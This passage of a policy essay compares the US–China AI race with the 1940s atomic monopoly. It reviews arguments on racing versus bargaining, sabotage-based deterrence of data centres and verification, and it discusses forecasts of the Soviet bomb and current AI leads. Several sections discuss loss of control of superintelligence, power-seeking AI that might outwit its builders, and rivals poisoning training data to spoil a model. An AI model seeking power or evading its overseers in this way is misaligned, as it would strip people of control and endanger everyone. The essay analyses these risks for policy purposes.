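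Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles. Two governments could look at the same models and each conclude that it was ahead, or that it would win a war. In a crisis, with AI systems producing more information than anyone could read, the governments might have little time to find out who was right. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a weaker country might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI to keep up.

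### Losing control of the technology, or of the government

Unlike a stored atomic bomb, an AI system could act on its own. Katzke and Futerman argue that people who expect superintelligence to be decisive should be especially worried about losing control of it. A system that could defeat the Chinese army could also defeat the American one. To get so far ahead of every rival, it would also need to have improved very quickly, leaving its makers hardly any time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

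Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how a race affects safety. Building a powerful AI is faster and easier without worrying about safety, so the less careful competitor has an advantage. A race also takes time and money away from safety research, makes it harder for the two countries to do that research together, and encourages secrecy, which limits public debate. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more.

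A government could understand all this and race anyway. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider equally bad. They go ahead because that is the larger risk. An agreement that brought the chance of China building it below 10 percent would reverse their decision.

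Katzke and Futerman also warn of a danger that did not exist in the 1940s. A president could not easily use atomic bombs against American citizens. But whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country as well. A country that raced to protect democracy from the Chinese Communist Party could therefore lose its own democracy.

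### Whether the rival would agree

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it is confident the other will too. People often describe an arms race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

They illustrate it with made-up scores. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The racer does better than the other country, but much worse than if it had kept the agreement, because racing is dangerous.

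With these scores, if the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspection could be "far from perfect" and still be enough. But if the reward for mutual restraint were 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, so a government that worries less about losing control needs to trust its rival much more.

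Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could spot a superintelligence project because it would need enormous data centres and would be separate from the AI that people use every day. The second claim seems doubtful, because the companies that say they want to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and use many of the same chips for both. Katzke and Futerman admit that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

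Ferguson expects a deal because China is behind and vulnerable, and so should want to talk now. In the first Cold War, he writes, the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models like Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb in the late 1960s. He also wants the American companies to agree among themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

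The difficulty is that the Soviets were behind and vulnerable in 1946, and they still didn't sign. Ferguson replies that Truman's government showed great restraint, while the present one shows far less, so China has more to fear than Stalin did. That may be true, but a rival will find it hard to trust a government that frightened it into negotiating. China may also prefer to wait. Ferguson reports Anthropic's own estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and a government can tolerate a good deal of fear for that long.

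Rendall and colleagues think the two countries could agree on less. They expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would defeat most restrictions. They have more hope for joint work on safety. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. They cite a Cold War example in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The leader gives up little by sharing in this way, and the sharing doesn't depend on inspection, but it would not end a race.

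### Sabotage in place of a treaty

A leader might also have to hold back because its rivals would wreck its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side dared to strike because the other could destroy it in return.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival try to build a superintelligence for itself without interfering. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other governments would therefore start by spying on the project. They might then bribe insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If this failed, they could attack the cooling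 systems or the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The paper estimates that burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

In the 1940s some people urged the United States, which had the lead, to attack the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the country that is behind in AI to attack the leader, which it can do because data centres are so fragile. The Soviets had no comparable way to stop work at Oak Ridge.

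*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence instead of a treaty. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would ban, and that mutual sabotage brings stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations". It does call for some understandings between governments, including a promise not to fortify data centres. It also suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspection, perhaps by AI systems that could report whether a site was breaking the rules without revealing anything else. Some of these measures are close to what Stimson's successors wanted, but the paper relies on the threat of sabotage to achieve them.

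Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and they find it hard to picture either country bombing the other's data centres. If they are right, the threat of sabotage would be weakest against a determined nuclear power, where deterrence would matter most.

Hendrycks and colleagues also favor covert sabotage because it leaves few traces. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might never know about the interference. But a threat only deters people who know about it, and a laboratory that blames a bad training run on its own mistakes will just try again.

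Governments would also find it hard to know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project becomes "destabilising" gradually, often inside a building that also runs ordinary commercial services. A government that acted too early would be attacking a business, but waiting for proof might leave it too late to act. Either mistake could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

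### Racing and bargaining in numbers

A simple comparison helps to show where these people really disagree. Racing pays if

(months of lead × monthly benefit) + (chance the lead is decisive × its value) − added risk of war or loss of control

is greater than

(chance the agreement holds × its value) − (chance it fails × the loss from being cheated).

The numbers here are illustrative, on a scale where an agreement that holds is worth 100. Each month of lead is worth 1. The lead has a 5 percent chance of being decisive, which would be worth 200, so that chance adds 10. The added risk from racing subtracts 30. The agreement has a 40 percent chance of holding and a 60 percent chance that the other side cheats, which is worth −50, so its expected value is 40 − 30 = 10.

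The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months. With a lead that long, racing is worth 49 + 10 − 30 = 29, which is more than the 10 that bargaining is worth, so the leader should race. Dan Wang estimated the American lead in AI at six to nine months. With a lead of 8 months, racing is worth 8 + 10 − 30 = −12, so the leader should bargain. Racing is the better choice only when the lead is longer than 30 months.

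The table shows how far each of the other numbers would have to move, on its own, to reverse the answer.

| Term | Illustrative number | With a 49-month lead, bargain if it is | With an 8-month lead, race if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of each month of lead | 1 | below about 0.6 | above about 3.8 |
| Chance that the lead is decisive | 5% | (no value is low enough) | above 16% |
| Added risk of war or loss of control | 30 | above 49 | below 8 |
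| Chance that the agreement holds | 40% | above about 53% | below about 25% |
| Value of an agreement that holds | 100 | above about 148 | below 45 |
| Loss from being cheated | 50 | below about 18 | above about 87 |

On these numbers Stimson should have raced, since even his lowest guess of four years is well over 30 months. But he would have disputed the numbers, because he had decided that the bomb could not force change on the Soviets, which lowers the monthly benefit, and he thought a good agreement might last forever. If an agreement that holds is worth 300, the right-hand side becomes 120 − 30 = 90, and he should have bargained even with a 49-month lead.

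The case for racing with a short lead in AI depends heavily on the chance that the lead is decisive. Someone who believes that AI will soon improve itself very quickly might raise that chance from 5 to 30 percent. Racing with an 8-month lead is then worth 8 + 60 − 30 = 38, which makes it better than bargaining. But Katzke and Futerman's main point is that the added risk rises with this chance, so the two estimates should be revised together. If the risk doubles from 30 to 60, racing is worth only 8 and bargaining is slightly better again.

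The chance that an agreement holds probably also depends on the length of the lead. The American government took almost eleven months after the Trinity test to present a plan, and a rival that will catch up in eight months has less reason to sign anything. If a short lead pushes the chance below about 25 percent, the case for bargaining over AI fails on these numbers, even though racing still comes out worse than nothing. The comparison also leaves out the possibility of racing and losing, which Rendall and colleagues count among the main dangers, so it somewhat favors racing.

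The answer also depends on whether the eight-month lead is temporary or keeps being renewed. An American company that stays eight months ahead of its Chinese rivals for four years benefits for about 49 months, as long as the United States benefited from its nuclear monopoly, although each month is worth less because the rivals have something nearly as good. On these numbers, racing would still be worthwhile if each month were worth more than about 0.6. The calculation should therefore use a lead close to 49 months if the American lead is expected to be renewed with every new model, and 8 months if China is expected to catch up for good.

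## The case that the bomb is a poor guide to AI

Comparing an eight-month lead in AI with the 49 months of the atomic monopoly assumes that the two are leads in the same kind of thing, and Gibbons thinks they are not. She writes that people have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have prevailed. She thinks the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas people who call for a new Manhattan Project usually want it to hurry.

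She and other sceptics point to several differences between AI and the bomb. These don't all favour the same policy, and some make an agreement both more desirable and harder to check.

### No explosion to detect

Soon after the Soviet test of 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman recalls in an essay for the Modern War Institute that some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. He expects superintelligence to arrive without so clear a sign. Spies would struggle to tell when a rival's models had begun to improve themselves, and even the people who made the system might argue for a while about what they had built.

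This weakens the plan to win a race and then slow down, because the winner may not know that it has won. It weakens the case for a bargain even more, because a treaty has to specify what it limits. Everyone knew what an atomic bomb was, so Henry Stimson could propose that everyone stop making them. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the world had seen Hiroshima, whereas the accidents people fear from AI can sound far-fetched. A government that wants an agreement on AI may have to convince others that the danger exists before it can negotiate terms.

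Uncertainty about a rival's AI could also lead to conflict. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a crushing advantage might attack to prevent it. Mueller's argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of Pennsylvania. (Artificial general intelligence roughly means AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as a person.)

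In the same collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one, because she thinks the murky years before AGI are the dangerous ones. Miles Brundage disagrees, because he thinks companies already cut corners on safety and security to keep up with one another. Brundage is more convincing, because Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and competitors have good reasons to hide what they are doing.

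### Whether AI can undo nuclear deterrence

Extra bombs stop being useful at some point, but there may be no such limit for more capable AI. Taken alone, this difference favours racing, because it is hard to see where two rivals would agree to stop.

James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks that nuclear weapons limit the value of a lead in AI. Their revolutionary feature, he argues, is that a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The enormous American advantage in warheads, soldiers and money hasn't stopped North Korea's weapons programme.

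Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. So even if AI made the United States far richer than China, China could still threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war over Taiwan.

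To escape this, a country would need AI that could either destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces at once or stop every weapon fired in return. Fearon doubts that AI can do either. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal, and no AI could reliably estimate the odds of success without real tests to learn from. Meanwhile, the defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A rival could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear bombs into the country, as traffickers already do with drugs.

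The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view. Fearon concedes that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that the other side's efforts to restore its forces could be dangerous as well as expensive. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might not be anyone's main worry in that case. Rehman thinks AI will help both those hiding weapons and those looking for them. The same technology that spots a submarine could fake satellite images or steer drones that imitate a submarine.

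If Fearon is right that a lead in AI can't be decisive, such a lead isn't worth taking great risks for, and a rival has less reason to attack to stop it. There is also less need for a sweeping agreement to prevent one country from dominating the other. This depends on the rival having nuclear forces that can survive an attack. China has them now, while the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1945, so an American lead in AI starts out less useful than the atomic monopoly was, at least for threatening the other side.

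Fearon's argument has a large gap. He says he has no considered view about AI systems that act on their own goals, and nuclear deterrence would do little to reassure someone who fears such systems.

### Whose lead it is

Truman could have accepted Stimson's proposal to stop making bombs because the government owned the factories, but the government does not own OpenAI or Anthropic. In a 2026 Caixin column, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), the historian Adam Tooze argues that it is unprecedented for a technology with such huge consequences for relations between states to come out of the commercial world of search engines and advertising.

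This makes a quick bargain harder, because the United States could not promise China that American companies would hold back until it had the power to make them. LaRoche and Panda, two specialists in nuclear policy, argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Limited control over companies also makes a national race harder to direct. Rehman worries that in a crisis a company might refuse to share its technology with the government, or hack a foreign rival on its own initiative.

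Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point, because both technologies raise the same concern about concentrated power. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might help others harm millions, though less immediately than a nuclear strike would. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear countries involve more than one person in the decision.

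The difference may not last. Rehman points out that Abraham Lincoln took over the telegraph network during the Civil War, and that a president could use emergency powers to make AI companies support the military. He also mentions a gentler proposal, in which companies would give the government earlier access to their models in return for intelligence about foreign threats and federal land for data centres. Either would give the government more control over the American lead, and it could use that control to race or to bargain.

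### Copying a model

Soviet spies obtained details of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still spent years finding uranium and building reactors. Someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it, though the theft doesn't provide the chips or staff to train the next one. Rehman notes that the most advanced American AI work is on company networks, outside secure government sites.

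Companies also give models away. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, general-purpose system that other people can improve.

Easy copying weakens the case for racing, because a lead is worth less if rivals can copy the leader's work. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the security failures of the Manhattan Project, warned against leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord thought that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key ideas would get out and rivals would stay close behind, so the leader would have little time left for safety. His argument counts heavily against the plan of getting two years ahead and spending the time on caution.

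The ease of copying AI models also undermines some of the bargains. A leader can't offer much by promising to share something its rival can steal, and no treaty can recall a model that people have already downloaded. On the other hand, the US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear what everybody else might do with such a model. Fearon's main worry is that AI could help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. If anyone on Earth could design and release a deadly infectious disease, he writes, more than one of 8 billion people would try. He thinks the two countries might cooperate against this, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did to stop more countries getting the bomb.

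In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that doesn't depend on keeping the models in a few hands. They want many kinds of defence, and say the most neglected is resilience, broadly society's ability to absorb harm and recover. A government that accepted this would put less effort into keeping its lead or negotiating a treaty, and more into measures such as disease surveillance and fixing software.

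### A technology with ordinary uses

In the 1940s nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth commercially, and only a few sites used it. People adopted AI far faster. ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release and 100 million within months, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024).

But using a chatbot is easier than reorganising a factory around AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Rehman summarises in his essay for the Modern War Institute, argues that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity and the internet, take years or decades to spread, and that how well a country absorbs them often matters more than inventing them first. On this view, an eight-month lead in building models could be much less important than a ten-year lead in putting them to work. Ding's argument favours training workers and helping ordinary businesses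 use AI over racing to build the best model, but it is not an argument for a bargain.

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes a similar comparison with electricity and the internet. In a 2026 paper with Bommasani, they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of drugs, which AI may help discover faster but which still need years of clinical trials. They also ask whether regulators could make testing faster.

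Some people reply that superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues answer partly with evidence about AI research. AI has improved rapidly on tasks where answers are easy to check, but when they had AI agents write research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because such results can go out of date quickly. Fearon's argument should hold for longer. Even a brilliant AI design for a swarm of drones would leave an army with thousands of small decisions about how to use it, and people would disagree about many of them.

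Ding's argument is weakest for cyberattacks. An attacker needs no factories to use a model that finds holes in software, as Anthropic's Mythos does. Fearon allows that a country might gain a great short-term military advantage if it alone could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its rival's command systems. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. But this is the military use of AI that most resembles a short monopoly, so a government might accept everything Ding says about the economy and still race in this area.

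Wide civilian use also makes an agreement harder to enforce. General Groves complained in 1945 that inspectors would have to nose into everyone's business to check a ban on atomic bombs, and checking a ban on AI could be even more intrusive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear plants are visible and have a narrow range of uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same software. Inspections strict enough to tell them apart would expose many of a country's military and commercial secrets.

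Vaynman and Volpe would therefore give up on limiting AI in general. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special hardware or watermarks that inspectors could check. Companies would have reason to join because governments would pay more for approved systems and could keep unapproved ones out of their markets. The plan is ingenious, but it does nothing about a civilian model that is dangerous in itself.

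AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further and calls the whole nuclear analogy a flawed basis for AI policy, chiefly because AI has so many uses. That seems too strong. As Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)*, people who want to check limits on AI can still learn from the long history of checking limits on nuclear weapons.

### A bomb has no aims

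An atomic bomb can explode by accident, but it can't decide to explode. Rehman says that even the doomsday machine people feared during the Cold War was a crude object, and that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people through locks, treaties and chains of command. The builders of a superintelligence would also have to control the system itself, which might outwit them.

The risk of losing control of AI is the difference that most favors an early bargain. In 1945 American officials could believe that the bomb was safe in American hands and dangerous in Soviet ones. A leader in AI that feared losing control of its own systems would have a selfish reason to want limits on both sides, a reason Secretary of State James Byrnes never had.

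But the same difference makes the case harder to make to a skeptical government. Zaidi and Dafoe note that fears about AI accidents depend more on theory, and that such accidents are probably harder to manage than nuclear ones because AI systems adapt. Sharing safety methods, the smaller agreement that Rendall and colleagues hope for, may not be easy either. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that more complicated safety technology required more trust and closer technical work. Each side risked giving away secrets when it explained how the technology worked. Simple locks on weapons may therefore be a misleadingly easy example, since AI safety is unlikely to be simple.

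Another objection is that the nuclear comparison makes people imagine the wrong kind of disaster. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, the disruption of the climate and food supply that could follow a nuclear war. In that comparison, AI would do its damage through failures that spread from one system to another, as disinformation already reduces trust in elections and news. This supports making many smaller repairs, but gives little support to a grand bargain over a single dangerous machine and none to racing.

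### What can be learned from one case

Someone who accepts all these differences can still learn from the 1940s, though less from how the monopoly ended than from how people behaved during it. Zaidi and Dafoe take this approach because the monopoly is a single case, and one outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome was. But the same four years contain dozens of occasions when officials received news, changed their minds or misjudged each other, and a historian can look for patterns among those.

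Zaidi and Dafoe find several lessons in the history of the bomb. Proposals that would normally sound naive can become official policy when people are frightened enough. Their supporters have different motives, some of them cynical, and the support may not last. Secrecy can do harm, and governments tend to muddle through with poor information and short-term aims rather than follow a strategy. These lessons depend on people and institutions rather than the physics of uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe think these are similar enough today for the lessons to apply, since presidents still rely on committees, worry about public opinion and read the news.

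Some of the circumstances were very different from today's. The talks began just after a catastrophic war, when fear of another was fresh, and this should have helped. But Zaidi and Dafoe also wrote in 2021 that the United States and the Soviet Union had more sharply opposed interests than today's great powers, and knew less about each other. The claim about opposed interests looks less certain now that American politicians talk so much about beating China.

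Hatz reviewed 43 works to see how researchers use the nuclear comparison. Some study the early years of the bomb, some study strategy between rival powers, and others study international agreements or domestic safety rules. The researchers agree on many of the differences that the sceptics list, including private control, the difficulty of inspecting software, and the lack of any shared alarm like the one after Hiroshima. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can still be useful in three ways that don't require AI to be much like a bomb.

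- It supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues started from mutual assured destruction and worked out how sabotage of data centres would differ from it.
- It gives warnings. Many of the works consider a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, for AI, and most of those conclude that a straight copy wouldn't work. Finding that out is useful.
- It makes bold ideas respectable. Serious people once proposed handing the world's dangerous atomic plants to an international authority, so a similar proposal for advanced chips is easier to discuss.

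This is a reasonable defence, but Hatz's selection of works favours it. She included only those that drew on nuclear history in some depth and made recommendations for AI, which would probably have excluded writers who thought the comparison was useless. The defence also applies better to careful researchers than to politicians, who mostly use the Manhattan Project to create a sense of urgency.

Tooze (2026) argues more generally, in *Against historic normalization*, that historical comparisons comfort people. Everyone knows that the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race and that the West "won" the Cold War, so comparing AI to it implies that things will turn out all right. This is a good point about the Cold War as a whole, but it applies less to the monopoly years, which ended with no agreement and a second nuclear power.

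Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians have written much more about the American side than the Soviet one. The record is therefore good on why Americans hesitated to make an offer but much thinner on how Stalin would have answered it, which is what people who want to trade away part of an AI lead would most like to know.

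## How long leads last and how well they are forecast

Throughout the monopoly, American scientists, generals and politicians predicted when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Their predictions are well documented, and nearly all of the dates they gave were too late.

### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

General Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, gave three different estimates in three months of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September 1945, Gordin writes, he told the War Department that the Soviets would need 7 to 10 years at an ordinary peacetime pace. In October he told a House committee that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how little it worried about security. In November he told senators that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, more likely 20.

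Vannevar Bush and James Conant had come much closer a year earlier, when they told Stimson that a country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years. Physicists who made public guesses soon after the war also tended to give short estimates. Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told Congress that the Soviets might need six years. In 1946, Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, and Frederick Seitz estimated five years after considering the ore, talent, industry and motives of several countries.

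| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | by late 1948 |
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952 to 1955 |
| October 1945 | Szilard | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965 |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | 1951 |
| September 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

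The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949, eight weeks after the last of these forecasts. The CIA gave the same dates again on 20 September, after the test but three days before Truman announced it.

Gordin noticed that people forecast "five years" in 1945, in 1947 and again in 1949, by which time it had come to mean five years from whenever they were speaking. Some meant the time until the Soviets understood how a bomb worked, and others meant the time until they had a working reactor, tested a bomb, built a stockpile, or had a bomber that could reach Chicago. Because so many clever people gave the same number, it looked well supported, although their reasons sometimes contradicted one another.

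A much cruder method would have been more accurate. The Americans had built their bomb in about three and a half years. Anyone who assumed that the Soviets would take as long, starting from Hiroshima, would have predicted early 1949.

### Why most forecasts were too long

Groves had bought up nearly all of the world's known uranium, and he thought the Soviets had no good ore of their own. He was more or less right, but he didn't expect them to build a bomb from bad ore. They did so by putting enormous numbers of people, many of them prisoners, to work in mines in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, a very wasteful method that Stalin accepted.

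Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. He had built the Pentagon, knew what a project of this size demanded, and couldn't believe that a country in ruins would manage it. Gordin, who is fairly kind to Groves, says that the obstacles Groves listed were the ones that held the Soviets up, and that his mistake was to leave out Stalin, who could deprive the rest of the economy to supply one project and take whole factories from Eastern Europe.

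Many politicians believed in an "atomic secret", a kind of formula that the United States could keep locked away. According to Oppenheimer's biographers, Truman asked him when the Russians would have the bomb, and when Oppenheimer said he didn't know, Truman answered "Never." The story may be embellished, but in January 1953, just after leaving office, Truman told a reporter that he still wasn't convinced the Soviets had a working bomb.

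In Gordin's account, people with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", and later admitted to a security hearing that "This was a bad guess." Insiders knew how hard the work had been and, unlike outsiders, knew about the uranium purchases. But hardly anyone allowed for the Soviet spies, and Groves, who knew the most about them, seems not to have considered them.

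Some of the forecasts also suited the people who made them. The Air Force, which would carry the bombs, expected the Soviets to have a bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected them to take longer. Neither forecast was easy to disprove, since the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union.

Because people expected the first Soviet test in 1953, it was also hard to get money for detecting one. In the spring of 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, discovered that nobody was watching the atmosphere for signs of a foreign explosion. The Air Force took on the job that September, but spent much of the following year arguing with officials and scientists who doubted that the methods would work or that the programme was worth its cost.

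### How the Soviets caught up

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He put it under Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and could supply prison labour as well as money, and kept the physicist Igor Kurchatov as its scientific head. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheaper methods.

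Kurchatov had excellent intelligence. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on information about it, so Kurchatov could check one account against the other. Soviet scientists had ideas for a better bomb, but Beria wanted the one he knew would work. So the device they exploded in 1949 was a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. They tested an improved design two years later.

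The Americans published some of the information that helped the Soviets. On 12 August 1945 the government released an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, known as the Smyth Report. Groves approved it partly to mark out what his scientists could talk about. It left out the design of the bomb but described the methods the Americans had tried for making plutonium and enriching uranium, and a rival could learn from it which ones had worked. The Soviets soon printed about 30,000 copies in Russian. Their translation kept a sentence, dropped from the American book edition, about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford.

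Germany supplied the Soviet program with material and people. Groves had arranged for American bombers to wreck the German uranium metal works at Oranienburg in March 1945, to keep it from the Soviets. But Soviet search teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide elsewhere in Germany, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved him about a year in building his first reactor. They also brought back Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist from the Oranienburg company, who showed them how to make uranium metal pure enough for a reactor.

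Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard history of the Soviet project, thought that they could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. In 1951 a congressional committee estimated the saving at 18 months or more. The saving may have been smaller, because Kurchatov spent most of the four years from 1945 to 1949 waiting for uranium and then for plutonium, which stolen designs could not supply.

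If Holloway is right about how much time espionage saved, Szilard, Bethe and Seitz forecast very well. They predicted a Soviet bomb in 1951, and without the spies they might have been correct almost to the year. Groves's longer estimates were badly wrong because of Stalin's ruthlessness. A reasonable physicist could allow for a determined government, but the spies were much harder to allow for.

### How the United States found out

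On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with a paper filter exposed to the air. Technicians later measured 85 radioactive decays a minute from the filter, above the alert threshold of 50. The previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes. Further flights found much stronger radioactivity as the cloud drifted across the Pacific and North America, and British aircraft detected the cloud over the North Atlantic.

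The chemists then had to rule out a reactor accident. When heavy atoms split, they leave a mixture of radioactive elements that decay at different, known rates, so the proportions in a sample show how long ago the atoms split. A reactor makes these elements continuously, so their ages vary. The elements on the filters had all formed at the same moment, on or very near 29 August, and only a bomb could have done that. A panel chaired by Vannevar Bush, which included Oppenheimer, reviewed the evidence and agreed.

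The Americans learned within about three weeks that their lead had ended, thanks to a detection system they had only just got working. Without it they might have gone on expecting a Soviet bomb in 1953, because the Soviets kept quiet about their test. Gordin thinks the Soviets feared that the United States would attack before they had built up a stockpile.

### The hydrogen bomb

Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, overruling a committee of scientists who opposed it. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. In the design that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually adopted, an atomic bomb sets off a separate stage of fusion fuel. Designers can make that stage very large, so the explosion has no obvious upper limit.

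The Americans tested a device of this kind on 1 November 1952, at Enewetak in the Pacific. It released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT, nearly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. But its fuel was liquid heavy hydrogen, which they had to keep at about −250°C. The device and its refrigeration equipment weighed more than 70 tons, so no aircraft could have carried them.

On 12 August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and a solid fusion fuel. An aircraft could carry it, and it had a yield of about 400,000 tons, but fusion provided only a fifth or less of its energy, and the design could not be scaled up much. On 22 November 1955 the Soviets tested a true two-stage bomb by dropping it from an aircraft. The Americans first dropped one in a test the following May, though their stockpile had included bombs of this type since 1954.

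The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The lead was nine months if the Soviet layered bomb qualifies, and three years if only a two-stage bomb does. The Soviets were six months ahead in dropping a two-stage bomb from an aircraft.

The three-year figure is the fairest comparison with the four-year atomic monopoly. Most historians think Soviet scientists worked out the two-stage design largely by themselves, with far less help from spies than they had with the atomic bomb. They were still quicker, because by then they had the plants, the materials and many experienced people.

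### Current measures of the lead in AI

Gordin sees the same weakness in forecasts about AI as in those of the 1940s, since many organisations hold private information and few specify exactly what they are predicting. Measuring the present gap should be easier, because companies sell access to their models and anyone can test them. The usual method is to find when a leading model first reached the follower's current score.

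*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) did this on 3 December with an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best models overall, so China is about three months ahead of the United States in models that anyone can download.

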